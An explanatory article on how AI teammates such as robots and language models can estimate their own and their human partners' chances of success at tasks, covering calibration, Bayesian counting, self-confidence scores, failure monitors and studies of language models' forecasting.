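# How an AI teammate can model its own and its partners' capabilities, and use the model to ask, help and explain

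## What does it mean for an AI to know what it and its teammates can do?

An AI agent that works with people, such as a robot on a hospital ward or a language model in an office, can estimate how likely it is to succeed at each kind of task and how likely each of its human partners is. It revises these estimates as results come in. Such an agent knows what it can do if its estimates match what then happens and guide its behaviour. Knowing in this sense does not require the agent to be conscious or to understand itself as a person does.

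The agent uses the estimates to decide whether to act alone, ask a person for help, offer a person help, or explain what it has done. The first three choices depend on comparing the agent's chances of success at a task with the person's, and an explanation can state that comparison. Errors in the estimates therefore lead to bad choices. An agent that overrates itself continues with work it should have handed over, and one that underrates its partners keeps offering help they do not need.

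### From human teams to human-AI teams

The idea comes from research on human teams. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recounts that psychologists have studied military teams in the field since the 1950s, and have also followed submarine crews and Antarctic expeditions. Researchers in this field generally define a team as a group whose members share a goal, hold different roles and depend on one another to get the job done. Because they depend on one another, members need some idea of what the others can do.

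In 1985, the psychologist Daniel Wegner named one version of that idea transactive memory. He was thinking of couples in which one partner remembers the birthdays, the other knows where the insurance papers are, and each knows which of them to ask. Later researchers applied the idea to work teams. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared understanding of "who knows what", and gives the example of a software team whose developers each specialise in one part of a system, so that getting anything fixed depends on knowing whom to consult. But groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows, and many teams overlook their own members' expertise, as *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) points out.

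Transactive memory draws on both a team member's view of her own abilities and her colleagues' view of them, which may differ. *Self-beliefs, transactive memory systems, and collective identification in teams* (2023) followed 78 human teams over time to examine how the two combine. An AI teammate likewise needs to estimate its own abilities and those of the people it works with.

A second line of research concerns shared mental models. A mental model is a person's working picture of how something functions and what it will do next, and teammates share one to the extent that their pictures agree. In a trauma team, shared expectations about roles and protocols let specialists coordinate quickly without much talking. People form mental models of equipment, tasks and each other. The National Academies committee uses "team mental model" for a member's model of her teammates, including their capabilities,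 limits, current goals and likely performance. It cites evidence that teams work better when these models are accurate as well as similar. Accuracy matters because teammates can agree on a wrong view of who is competent.

In back-up behaviour, one member steps in when another is overloaded or failing. This requires some overlap in roles, so that one member can do another's job, and judgement about other people. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 empirical studies of people working with artificial agents, describes the aim of good teamwork as knowing what to provide, to which member, and when.

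The idea of treating a machine as a teammate was already several decades old when the National Academies committee reviewed the field in 2022. The committee wrote before chat assistants built on language models came into wide use, and it judged that the AI systems of the day fell well short of being effective teammates. By its test, a teammate has a role of its own and others depend on it to do its part, so a search dog qualifies but a soldier's map or helmet does not, even though it improves his performance. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had objected to the metaphor, arguing that the word "teammate" promises more than designers can deliver and obscures the fact that people remain in charge. He preferred terms such as "supertools". The committee granted that his argument had merit but kept the word, adding that a teammate need not be anyone's equal in ability or authority. The choice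 of word matters little here, because a supertool that passes difficult work to a person still needs to estimate which work is difficult for it.

One experiment the committee describes shows what can go wrong without such estimates. Researchers put an AI into a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It could exchange messages with the two people in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what information they would need. They had to ask for it, and the crew processed its targets more slowly. Over time the people adopted the machine's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. The committee concluded that for a crew to coordinate as well as a really good team, the AI would need a very deep model of its human teammates, including how they vary from day to day. It thought this goal was probably optimistic.

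The committee listed whether findings about human teams carry over to human-AI teams among the gaps in the research. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a more recent review, concludes that human-AI teams do better when they exploit the differences between people and machines than when they try to reproduce human teamwork. This makes estimates of who can do what more important, if anything, because a team has to know where the differences lie to exploit them. People also differ from one another. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, report studies in which participants with low spatial ability gained the most from an agent with more autonomy, and they infer that much of an agent's value comes from assessing its human teammates and adjusting to them.

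### Estimates of oneself and of others

For example, a robot with a camera and an arm might work beside a technician, Ana, in a hospital pharmacy. Their tasks include reading handwritten labels and counting loose tablets.

A *capability* is the probability that a particular person or agent succeeds at a given kind of task under stated conditions. It changes when the person or agent, the kind of task or the conditions change. For example, Ana's chance of reading a handwritten label correctly in a quiet hour is one capability, and her chance of doing so at the end of a double shift is another.

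The *self-model* is the agent's set of estimates of its own capabilities, with its uncertainty about each. After thousands of printed labels, the robot might estimate its chance of success with the next one at 0.99 and have little reason to doubt that figure. For a type of packaging it has met twice, it might estimate 0.7, but the true figure could be almost anything. An estimate that the agent states before starting a task is its in-advance confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes this from after-the-fact confidence, which the agent states when it has its own answer to look at. Only in-advance confidence can help an agent decide whether to start, and language models tend to set it too high.

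The *partner model* contains the agent's estimates of what a human partner can do and is willing to do. Some roboticists call these estimates artificial trust. For example, the robot might expect Ana to read a certain doctor's handwriting correctly because she has worked with him for years.

*Willingness* is the probability that a person will do a task they are able to do. Ana may be good at counting tablets but unlikely to interrupt a phone call to the ward to do it. Research on trust between people makes a similar distinction. Chen and colleagues describe trust as beliefs about a partner's competence, benevolence and integrity, and say that perceived competence is the main factor in whether people delegate work. An agent that records only competence will keep asking the most skilled person for help, even when she is busy.

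### Calibration and discrimination

A set of forecasts can be good in calibration and useless in discrimination, or the reverse. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. A well-calibrated robot correctly reads about eight in ten of the labels to which it gives a 0.8 chance. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The robot discriminates well if it gives lower probabilities to the labels it later misreads than to those it reads correctly.

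Ten made-up forecasts can show how the two differ. Suppose three agents read the same ten labels, and each gets the first six right and the last four wrong. They differ only in the forecasts they made beforehand.

| Labels | Result | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 5 and 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| 8 to 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.4 |

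Agent A is perfectly calibrated because it said 0.6 ten times and was right six times. But since every forecast was the same, they don't help identify which labels it will misread. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a constant forecast of 0.6 to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination.

Agent B is the reverse. It ranked the labels perfectly, giving every label it read correctly a higher forecast than every label it misread. But its forecasts average 0.91, while its success rate was 0.6. It gave four labels a forecast of 0.85 and misread all four. *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model* has a medical example of the same fault, in which a model predicts a 7% risk for one patient and 1% for another, when the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The model has the patients in the right order, but a doctor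 who relied on the 7% would badly underestimate the first patient's risk.

Agent C is calibrated and discriminates somewhat. It estimated a 0.8 chance of reading each of five labels correctly, and it read four of them correctly. It estimated a 0.4 chance for each of the other five and read two correctly.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a short list, it can be calculated without drawing the curve. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* describes an equivalent count, the share of all possible success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast. By convention, a tie counts as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs.

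- For agent A all 24 pairs are ties, so the score is 12/24 = 0.5, which is chance.
- Agent B wins all 24 and scores 1.
- Agent C wins 12 pairs, ties 10 and loses 2. Its score is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

If all three agents are told to ask a person whenever the forecast is below 0.5, Agents A and B never ask, so both make all four errors. Agent C asks about five labels, two of which it would have read correctly, and makes one error on the other five.

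Agent B's fault is easier to repair. Anyone who had seen these ten results could tell it to ask for help whenever its forecast is below 0.9. It would then make no errors and no needless requests on these labels, though ten results are too few to promise the same on the next ten. Changing the threshold would not fix agent A, because its forecasts don't separate the labels it reads correctly from the ones it gets wrong. It behaves like an agent that treats all handwriting as one kind of task. To do better, it would have to divide handwriting into smaller kinds, perhaps by doctor or by how smudged the ink is, and it would then have fewer past cases of each kind to learn from.

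An agent with middling discrimination has to withhold many correct answers to keep its errors low, even when its calibration is good. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers a quarter of its questions wrongly and has an AUROC of 0.71, the same as agent C's. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers too. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. When an agent with a human partner withholds an answer, it often asks somebody instead, so weak discrimination takes up the partner's time.

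### Transparency, explanation and justification

*Transparency* means making the agent's state, reasons and expected results available to the people who work with it. For example, a small screen on the robot could display its chance of reading the label in front of it. The National Academies committee distinguishes this kind of live display from explainability, which looks back at the reasons for an action or recommendation. When time is short, the committee expected people to base their decisions on the live display and use explanations mainly to improve their understanding of the system for next time. People can also share information about themselves with the agent. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* (2021) argues that people and agents work better as a team the better they understand each other's capabilities and limits. In the pharmacy, this would mean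 that Ana tells the robot when she is tired.

An *explanation* is an account of why the agent acted as it did. For example, the robot might explain that it handed Ana a label because its camera could not resolve the last two letters. A *justification* is an account of why the action was reasonable, given the evidence the agent had. The robot might justify handing over the label by pointing out that Ana has read such labels more reliably than it has.

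A good reason for an action is often the reason the robot took it, but not always. Suppose a programmer has given the robot a rule that sends every handwritten label to a person after six in the evening. A label arrives at seven, and the robot passes it to Ana because of the rule. Ana may also read handwriting better, which would be a good reason for the handover, but it played no part in the robot's decision. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that accounts which AI systems give after the fact can mislead in this way. The committee's definition of explainability calls for explanations that are both satisfactory and accurate, and an account can easily satisfy Ana without being accurate.

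### The pharmacy in numbers

We can compare the agent's choices by assigning points to each outcome. A correct result earns 10 points, an error loses 20, and a task left undone scores 0. If either partner interrupts the other, that loses 3 points. These values are invented, but their proportions are meant to suit a pharmacy, where a wrong drug is worse than a late one.

A label in a doctor's handwriting comes down the line. The robot can read it alone, interrupt Ana to ask her, or leave it. Later Ana starts to count loose tablets, and the robot can let her continue or interrupt and offer to do it. In each case, it can then explain its choice to her. To guide it, the robot has a short record of how each of them has done so far.

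| | Handwritten labels | Loose tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 6 right, 4 wrong | 18 right, 0 wrong |
| Ana | 8 right, 1 wrong | 5 right, 3 wrong |

These results come from tasks that one or the other took on. They don't measure how often Ana agrees to help when the robot interrupts her.

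## How can an agent estimate and update its own competence?

The pharmacy robot has tried ten handwritten labels and read six correctly. Its success rate is 0.6, but ten labels are weak evidence about the next thousand and no evidence about tasks the robot has never tried. Three methods can improve on this raw rate. The robot can count its successes and failures and track how uncertain its estimate is. It can simulate a task before starting and see how often the simulation succeeds. Or its designers can train a separate program on recordings of past runs to recognise a failure that is under way or about to start.

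These methods are useful at different times. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes assessment before a task, which predicts performance, from assessment during it, which lets the robot adapt or change its goal, and assessment afterwards, which informs what the robot does next time. The paper's running example is a robot that fetches bolts and screws for a person building gearboxes. Before starting, the robot could estimate its chance of filling the bin on time. During the task, repeated attempts at the same screw suggest a problem. Afterwards, the robot can compare its predicted and actual finishing times to check its forecast.

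Norton and colleagues define proficiency more broadly than capability, to include how likely the robot is to accomplish the task, to what extent, within what time, across what range of surroundings, and by what standard. For example, whether a robot that fills the bin an hour late has succeeded depends on the standard. Someone therefore has to set the time limit and the standard before proficiency can be expressed as a single probability.

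### Counting successes and failures

The robot doesn't know its true success rate on handwritten labels, which could be any number between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b gives each possible rate p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). When a and b are both 1, all rates have the same weight, which is a reasonable starting point for an agent with no experience.

The robot then updates the weights after each label. If its true rate is p, it had a chance p of reading the label correctly, so it multiplies the weight of each p by p after a success and by 1−p after a failure. Each multiplication raises one exponent by one, so the robot only has to add 1 to a after a success, or 1 to b after a failure.

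If the robot starts with Beta(1,1), then reads six labels correctly and four incorrectly, its distribution becomes Beta(7,5). The mean of Beta(a,b) is a/(a+b), here about 0.58, which is also the probability the robot should give to reading the next label correctly. The standard deviation is about 0.14, so the true rate could plausibly be 0.45 or 0.7. If the robot misreads one more label, the distribution becomes Beta(7,6) and the mean falls to 0.54. After a thousand labels, one misreading would move the mean by less than 0.001.

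This arithmetic assumes the ten labels were all of one kind. Suppose instead that five were clear and five smudged, and that the robot read all the clear ones but only one of the smudged.

| Labels | Read correctly | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All handwritten | 6 of 10 | Beta(7,5) | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Clear | 5 of 5 | Beta(6,1) | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Smudged | 1 of 5 | Beta(2,5) | 0.29 | 0.16 |

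The pooled figure of 0.58 is too low for clear labels and too high for smudged ones. A robot that relied on it would ask Ana about labels it can read, or get smudged ones wrong without asking. More experience wouldn't help if half the labels were still smudged, because the pooled mean would stay near the middle while its standard deviation shrank. The robot would become more certain of a number that is wrong for every label. Splitting the record into clear and smudged labels fixes this, provided the robot can tell them apart before it tries to read them, but each half has only five results.

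An estimate based on counts responds slowly when the environment changes. Suppose the robot has read 90 of 100 labels correctly, for a mean of 0.89, and then its camera lens gets scratched. After ten misreadings in a row the mean is still 0.81, because the old successes count as much as the new failures. A common remedy is to shrink both counts a little before each update. If the robot had multiplied them by 0.9 every time, the same ten misreadings would have lowered its estimate to about 0.31. But the estimate would never have rested on more than about ten results' worth of evidence, so it would have fluctuated even when nothing was changing.

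Rare failures are harder to estimate. The robot has counted loose tablets 18 times without an error, which gives Beta(19,1) and a mean of 0.95. But a robot that miscounts one time in twenty would have a 40% chance of making no errors in 18 counts. To be 95% sure that it errs less than once in a thousand counts, the robot would need about 3,000 counts without a mistake. Discounting old results makes this worse, because it reduces the weight of the long record needed to estimate rare failures.

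Counting doesn't require a model of how the world works, so errors in such a model can't affect the estimate. But the estimate depends on how tasks are divided into kinds, and that division can be wrong in the same way the pooled labels were.

### Simulating the task in advance

An agent with a model of the world can estimate its competence at a task it has never tried by simulating the task many times. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework based on this idea, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. In the paper's example, a driverless truck delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it. A dispatcher who knows little about the truck's software has to decide before each run whether to send it.

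The truck plans with a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the possible situations, the actions open to the truck in each, the probability that an action leads to each new situation, and a reward for every step. A program called a solver then works out a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in any situation. The framework has five factors, each of which concerns a part of this process:

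- *Alignment with user intent* is whether the agent has turned what the user wants into the right task and rewards.
- *Model validity* is whether the model matches the real world closely enough.
- *Solver quality* is whether the policy is good enough, given that solvers nearly always approximate.
- *Outcome assessment* is how favourable the likely results are if the agent follows the policy.
- *Historical performance* is what earlier attempts at this task and similar ones suggest.

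Israelsen and colleagues work out and test formulas for outcome assessment and solver quality. For the other three factors, they propose candidate measures and describe the open problems. The pharmacy robot's Beta counts would be a simple version of historical performance, but the counts don't determine how much success at one task should raise the estimate for a similar one.

Designers could instead list the assumptions they made, such as working sensors and ordinary weather, and have the agent check each one during the task. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex agent depends on so many assumptions that checking them could take more computing than the planning itself. A broken assumption also changes the odds of success but doesn't determine the outcome, since the truck might still get through if the gang's motorcycles break down. Simulating the whole task shows how the assumptions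 together affect the outcome.

#### How the outcome score works

The user first sets a standard s, the worst result they would accept. The agent runs its policy many times in simulation and gives each run a number z for how well it went, such as its total reward. If f(z) is the distribution of these numbers, two averages compare it with the standard:

U = ∫ (z − s) f(z) dz, over results above s

L = ∫ (s − z) f(z) dz, over results below s

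U is the average amount by which runs beat the standard, counting the runs that miss it as zero. L is the average shortfall, with the runs that beat the standard counting as zero. The score is then

(U^k − L^k) / (U^k + L^k)

where k controls how sharply the score changes around the balance point. With k = 1 it is simply (U − L)/(U + L). It is 1 if every run beats the standard, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance.

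This score combines how often the agent fails with how badly, so it is not a probability of success. In one of the paper's examples, half the runs end at 25 and half at −5, and the standard is 0. U is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the score is 0.67 even though only half the runs beat the standard. In the pharmacy, a correct label earns 10 points and an error loses 20. With a 0.58 chance of success, U is 5.8 and L is 8.3, so the score is −0.18 even though the robot will probably read the label correctly.

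Israelsen and colleagues also describe a simpler version, the Omega ratio, which is the chance of meeting the standard divided by the chance of missing it. An Omega ratio of 3 means a 0.75 chance of success. This is a capability in the ordinary sense, and it is easier to compare with a person's record when deciding who should do a task.

In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its destination, and the truck's score was below 0. The truck was following the best possible policy, so its score was low because of the roads and the gang. On an easier network with several escape routes, the score fell to −1 when the solver had not finished computing the policy. A dispatcher who saw only the two scores could not tell that the first truck needed an easier job and the second truck's solver needed more computing time.

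The solver-quality score is meant to separate these cases. It compares the agent's solver with a trusted one, and a score of 1 means they do equally well. On a network of 13 junctions, solvers that looked six to ten steps ahead matched the trusted solver, which looked nine ahead. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough on a network of 45 junctions, where a solver that did so scored 0.43 against a trusted solver that looked 25 ahead. To avoid running the trusted solver every time, the researchers trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict how well the trusted solver would do.

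#### An aircraft that forecasts its own mission

Few users could say what total reward they would accept from a truck. They could say how many deliveries they want. Generalized outcome assessment therefore lets the user rank concrete outcomes, from worst to best, and pick the lowest acceptable one. The integrals become sums:

U = Σ (z − s + 1) P(z), over outcomes at or above s

L = Σ (s − z) P(z), over outcomes below s

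The extra 1 gives the agent credit for an outcome that only just meets the standard. The score is again (U − L)/(U + L).

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025), tried this on a simulated drone with a 2.6-metre wingspan. The drone had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could. It planned its flight using a neural network that predicted its movements and had been trained on 40,000 simulated flights with random controls. The researchers simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second.

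In calm air the drone almost always reached three targets. In the wind it averaged 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and sometimes reached four or none. On average it finished with 52% of its battery in calm air and 27% in the wind. It took about as long to reach its first target in either condition (17 and 16 seconds), but its times varied twice as much in the wind. A supervisor would see the resulting scores as verbal labels.

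| Can the drone... | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| finish with at least 40% battery? | very good | very bad |
| reach its first target within 20 seconds? | very good | very good |
| visit at least three targets? | very good | even chance |
| visit at least four targets? | very bad | very bad |

To show where the last two answers for windy weather come from, we can make up counts that fit the published average and spread. Suppose one of 25 flights reached no targets, three reached one, seven reached two, ten reached three and four reached four. For a standard of three targets, U is (10×1 + 4×2)/25 and L is (7×1 + 3×2 + 1×3)/25. The score is (18 − 16)/34, or 0.06, which is close to even. For a standard of four, the score is (4 − 37)/41, or −0.80.

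The study shows that the score responds sensibly to wind, battery use and the spread of results. The researchers didn't compare the drone's forecasts with real flights, so we don't know whether they are accurate. The simulation also included the wind, so if the weather forecast had been wrong, the drone would have simulated the wrong mission and produced a confident score for it.

Twenty-five flights are also too few to reveal rare failures. A fault that occurs in one flight in fifty has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 25 flights. The score for visiting three targets in calm air was 1 (complete confidence), whereas 25 successes out of 25 would give a Beta mean of only 0.96. An agent could avoid this overstatement by applying the Beta update to its simulated results. It could also run more simulations, as the truck did, but these only reveal failures that the model allows for. For example,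 Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to save petrol by lying in ambush. If the gang always gives chase in the model, no simulated delivery will include an ambush, however many the agent runs.

#### Checking the forecasts against results

Israelsen and colleagues admit that their scores come largely from the agent's own model of the task, which may be wrong. The framework offers some protection, since a low score for model validity would cast doubt on a high outcome score. But measuring how well a model fits requires records of real runs, which a truck lacks on its first day in a new town. So they recommend comparing forecasts with actual outcomes using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better.

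The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. On the ten label forecasts, imaginary agent A scores 0.24, B scores 0.29 and C scores 0.20. Agent B does worst despite its perfect ranking, because it was so overconfident about the labels it misread.

The US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, the programme aimed to develop learning systems that could identify their abilities, the conditions under which they learned them, and where their strategies apply. DARPA now lists the programme as complete. One contractor, BAE Systems, delivered software called MindfuL, which Aviation Today (2020) described as a way to audit a machine-learning system. The company said that MindfuL could estimate which conditions affect performance, predict a competency score, and detect, at a basic level,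 an environment the system had not been trained for.

Israelsen and colleagues recount that DARPA asked its contractors for measures of four things. *Coverage* is whether the assessment includes everything that affects competence, and *correctness* is whether it gets each effect right. *Fidelity* is whether it predicts the level of competence accurately, and *reliability* is whether the agent then stays at that level. The Brier score measures fidelity, so it would show that the assessment had left out the ambush, a failure of coverage, only after the gang had robbed a few trucks.

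### Noticing that a forecast is out of date

Simulation is too slow to repeat constantly. Conlon and colleagues needed 46.7 seconds to simulate the drone's missions, which is most of the time the mission takes. Calculating the scores took less than a thousandth of a second. A ground robot can stop while it recalculates, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a method that needs less computation because a wheeled robot simulates its route again only when something surprising happens. Before setting off, the robot simulates the drive ten times, estimates its chance of arriving within 60 seconds of driving, and stores its predicted position at each moment. Every second, it compares its actual position with these predictions by computing a surprise index, which is the total probability of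 all outcomes that were less likely under the model than the observed one. The index is near 1 for an ordinary observation and near 0 for a very unlikely one. For example, if the predicted position is a certain point, give or take a metre, and the robot is two metres behind it, the index is about 0.05. If the index drops below a threshold, the robot runs new simulations and reports an updated chance of arriving in time.

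The researchers tested the index in simulation and on a real robot, with 20 runs in each condition. The real robot either drove over sandbags or met a cardboard box in its path. The index was significantly lower when the robot's model omitted the sandbags than when it included them. The index therefore measures how wrong the model is rather than how hard the drive is.

On average, each check took 0.003 seconds and each new simulation took 46.17 seconds. With a higher threshold, the robot simulated more often, and its reported score stayed closer to the score it would have had if it had simulated at every step. The researchers used that every-step score as their standard of accuracy, so the experiment shows how well the shortcut approximates simulating at every step. It doesn't show whether the simulations estimated the robot's chances correctly.

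A new simulation also helps only if the robot can add the relevant new information to its model. These robots could recognise what was blocking them and add it, the real one with the help of a tag that the researchers had stuck to the box. If a robot fell behind because of a worn tyre, the index would drop, but the next simulation would still be run with a good tyre and make the same wrong prediction. If the index kept giving low readings despite new simulations, that would be a reason to stop relying on the model. Designers must also choose which quantities to monitor, since this robot tracked only its position and would not have noticed a battery draining too fast until it slowed down.

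### Training a separate predictor of failure

Many newer robots have no explicit world model to simulate with. Instead, a single large neural network, called a policy, turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Researchers can record many runs of such a robot, label each a success or a failure, and train a small second network, called a probe, to distinguish them using signals inside the policy. The probe then monitors new runs and flags likely failures.

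*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that failure monitors worked much better on one set of simulated tasks than on a physical robot. On the simulated tasks, every monitor tested separated failed from successful attempts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. On the physical robot, the same kind of monitor scored 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, where 0.5 is chance.

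The researchers attribute the monitors' weaker results on the physical robot to how little of each failure the recordings contain. A person operating a real robot stops it soon after something goes wrong, so only about two seconds of a failed attempt, 9 to 14% of the recording, come after the failure begins. If they are right, stopping the robot promptly makes the recordings less useful for training monitors. They also tested whether a shortage of examples could explain the results, since the monitors learned from at most 11 failures of one task and 14 of the other. When they trained monitors on equally small samples of simulated runs, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. Their best monitor for the physical robot reached 0.84, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 1.00, so its discrimination could be anywhere from weak to perfect.

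A monitor can also raise an alarm too early. On two of the simulated sets of tasks, one monitor gave earlier warnings than the others, but 29 to 38% of its alarms came before the failure had started. Such an alarm might reflect real signs of the coming failure, or something harmless that happened to accompany failures in training.

Probes of this kind have trouble when the surroundings change. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that a policy's internal signals mix the scene's appearance with the robot's actions, and that a small probe has difficulty separating the two and transfers poorly to other tasks. A probe trained on white bottles might flag a failure when the bottles are brown, even if the arm is moving well. ActProbe avoids this by ignoring the images and using a task label and two numbers calculated from the robot's movement commands. It therefore also works with commercial policies whose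 internal signals users can't access.

To predict rare or new failures, a monitor can look for signs that the robot can't handle its situation. The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm when the camera images are unfamiliar to the policy and the movements it proposes vary widely. Unfamiliar images alone are often harmless, so requiring both signs avoids many false alarms. The system still predicted 91% of failures. Where a failure could hurt someone or break something expensive, the paper suggests raising an alarm on either sign alone, which gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

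A third system, Sentinel, detects erratic behaviour from sudden changes in the robot's planned movements, and uses a model that interprets images to detect when the robot is moving smoothly but making no progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which presents Sentinel, says that there may be other kinds of failure, and that a guarantee on how many failures the system catches would require data from both successful and failed runs. Failed runs take longer to collect when the robot is more reliable.

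Sentinel detects failures as they happen and doesn't try to predict them. Other monitors give some warning, but only after the robot has started, so they can only help it decide when to stop. To decide whether to start at all, an agent still needs counts of past outcomes, a simulation or, if it is a language model, its own forecast.

Training can improve such estimates too. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained a second model that uses four features to judge and correct a robot's first assessment of itself. The standard corrections, Platt calibration and isotonic regression, raise or lower the robot's forecasts without reversing their order, so they could help agent B but not agent A. In a simulated navigation task and a task with a real robot arm, the second model calibrated the forecasts as well as the standard methods did,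 and it discriminated very well even where the first assessment had discriminated much less well.

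## Do language models know what they can do?

A person can describe a task to a language model and ask how likely the model is to succeed at it. The model might answer 80%. Unlike the Beta counts, this method needs no record of past results, and it needs no simulation. The model generates the figure the same way it generates any other text, so only comparing its forecasts with actual results can show whether they are reliable.

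Researchers have made such comparisons since at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They distinguished P(True), the probability that an answer the model has already given is correct, from P(IK) (for "I know"), the probability, estimated before the model tries to answer a question, that it knows the answer. They trained a predictor to estimate P(IK), which is a form of in-advance confidence.

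Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Steyvers and Peters reviewed the evidence for it in language models in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025). Some of the studies they reviewed conclude that models fail to notice gaps in their knowledge, while others conclude that models can tell which problems they will solve. Some studies use the confidence a model states, and others infer its confidence, for example from the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Steyvers and Peters report that larger models tend to be better in both calibration and discrimination, but later experiments on longer and more practical tasks give less reason to expect larger models to be better.

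### Forecasts before a task

Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They told each model not to solve the problem yet, and warned that a wrong forecast of success could lead to a very serious mistake. They then had the model attempt each task separately. They switched off the private reasoning that many newer models do before they reply, because a model could otherwise use it to solve the task and then report its confidence in a finished answer.

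Every model overestimated its success rate, but most discriminated better than chance between tasks they would complete and tasks they would fail. Among the Llama and GPT models, the more capable ones were no better at forecasting. The more capable Claude models had better calibration and discrimination, but most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

The newest models in that study date from late 2025. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports a similar test on newer models, which completed tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each model forecast its chance of success after reading the task description but before acting. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average forecast was than the actual success rate.

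| Model | Easier set of tasks | Harder set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

The large model, GLM-5.2, was the least overconfident, which fits the pattern Steyvers and Peters describe. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by as much as their success rates fell. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by answering "50%" to everything.

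### Learning from failure

To test whether overconfident models become more careful with experience, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts, each to write a piece of code. The model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and it could decline any contract. Before deciding, it stated its estimated chance of success. Its earlier contracts, code and results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

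The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and the researchers used every one, so half the contracts were solvable. On average, a model that accepted every contract would make nothing, and one that perfectly predicted its success would earn $4.50 from nine contracts.

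GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of them, which is the right proportion, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make much more money. Capability alone doesn't explain which models learned, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

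The successful models became more selective but not much better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Their AUROC rose only slightly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's didn't rise at all. Being more selective can still increase a model's earnings, as a higher threshold would for agent B, because a model that accepts every contract gains nothing from its ability to rank them.

None of the models fully corrected its overconfidence. Even at the ninth contract, their average forecasts were above 0.5, although they could complete only half of the contracts. An agent that began with a Beta(1,1) prior and then recorded four successes and four failures would forecast exactly 0.5.

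#### Were the choices rational?

Bad choices can come from bad forecasts or from ignoring good ones. Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model's choices were consistent with its own forecasts. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, and in each group found the forecast cut-off that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions.

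A cut-off also implies something about how the model values money. If a model with w dollars accepts contracts above a forecast of p and declines those below it, then at exactly p it should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

p × u(w+1) + (1−p) × u(w−1) = u(w)

Here u is the utility, or value to the model, of having a given amount of money. If the cut-off is 0.7 when the model has made no money yet, then setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. The model chooses as if losing a dollar were about 2.3 times as bad as winning one is good. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

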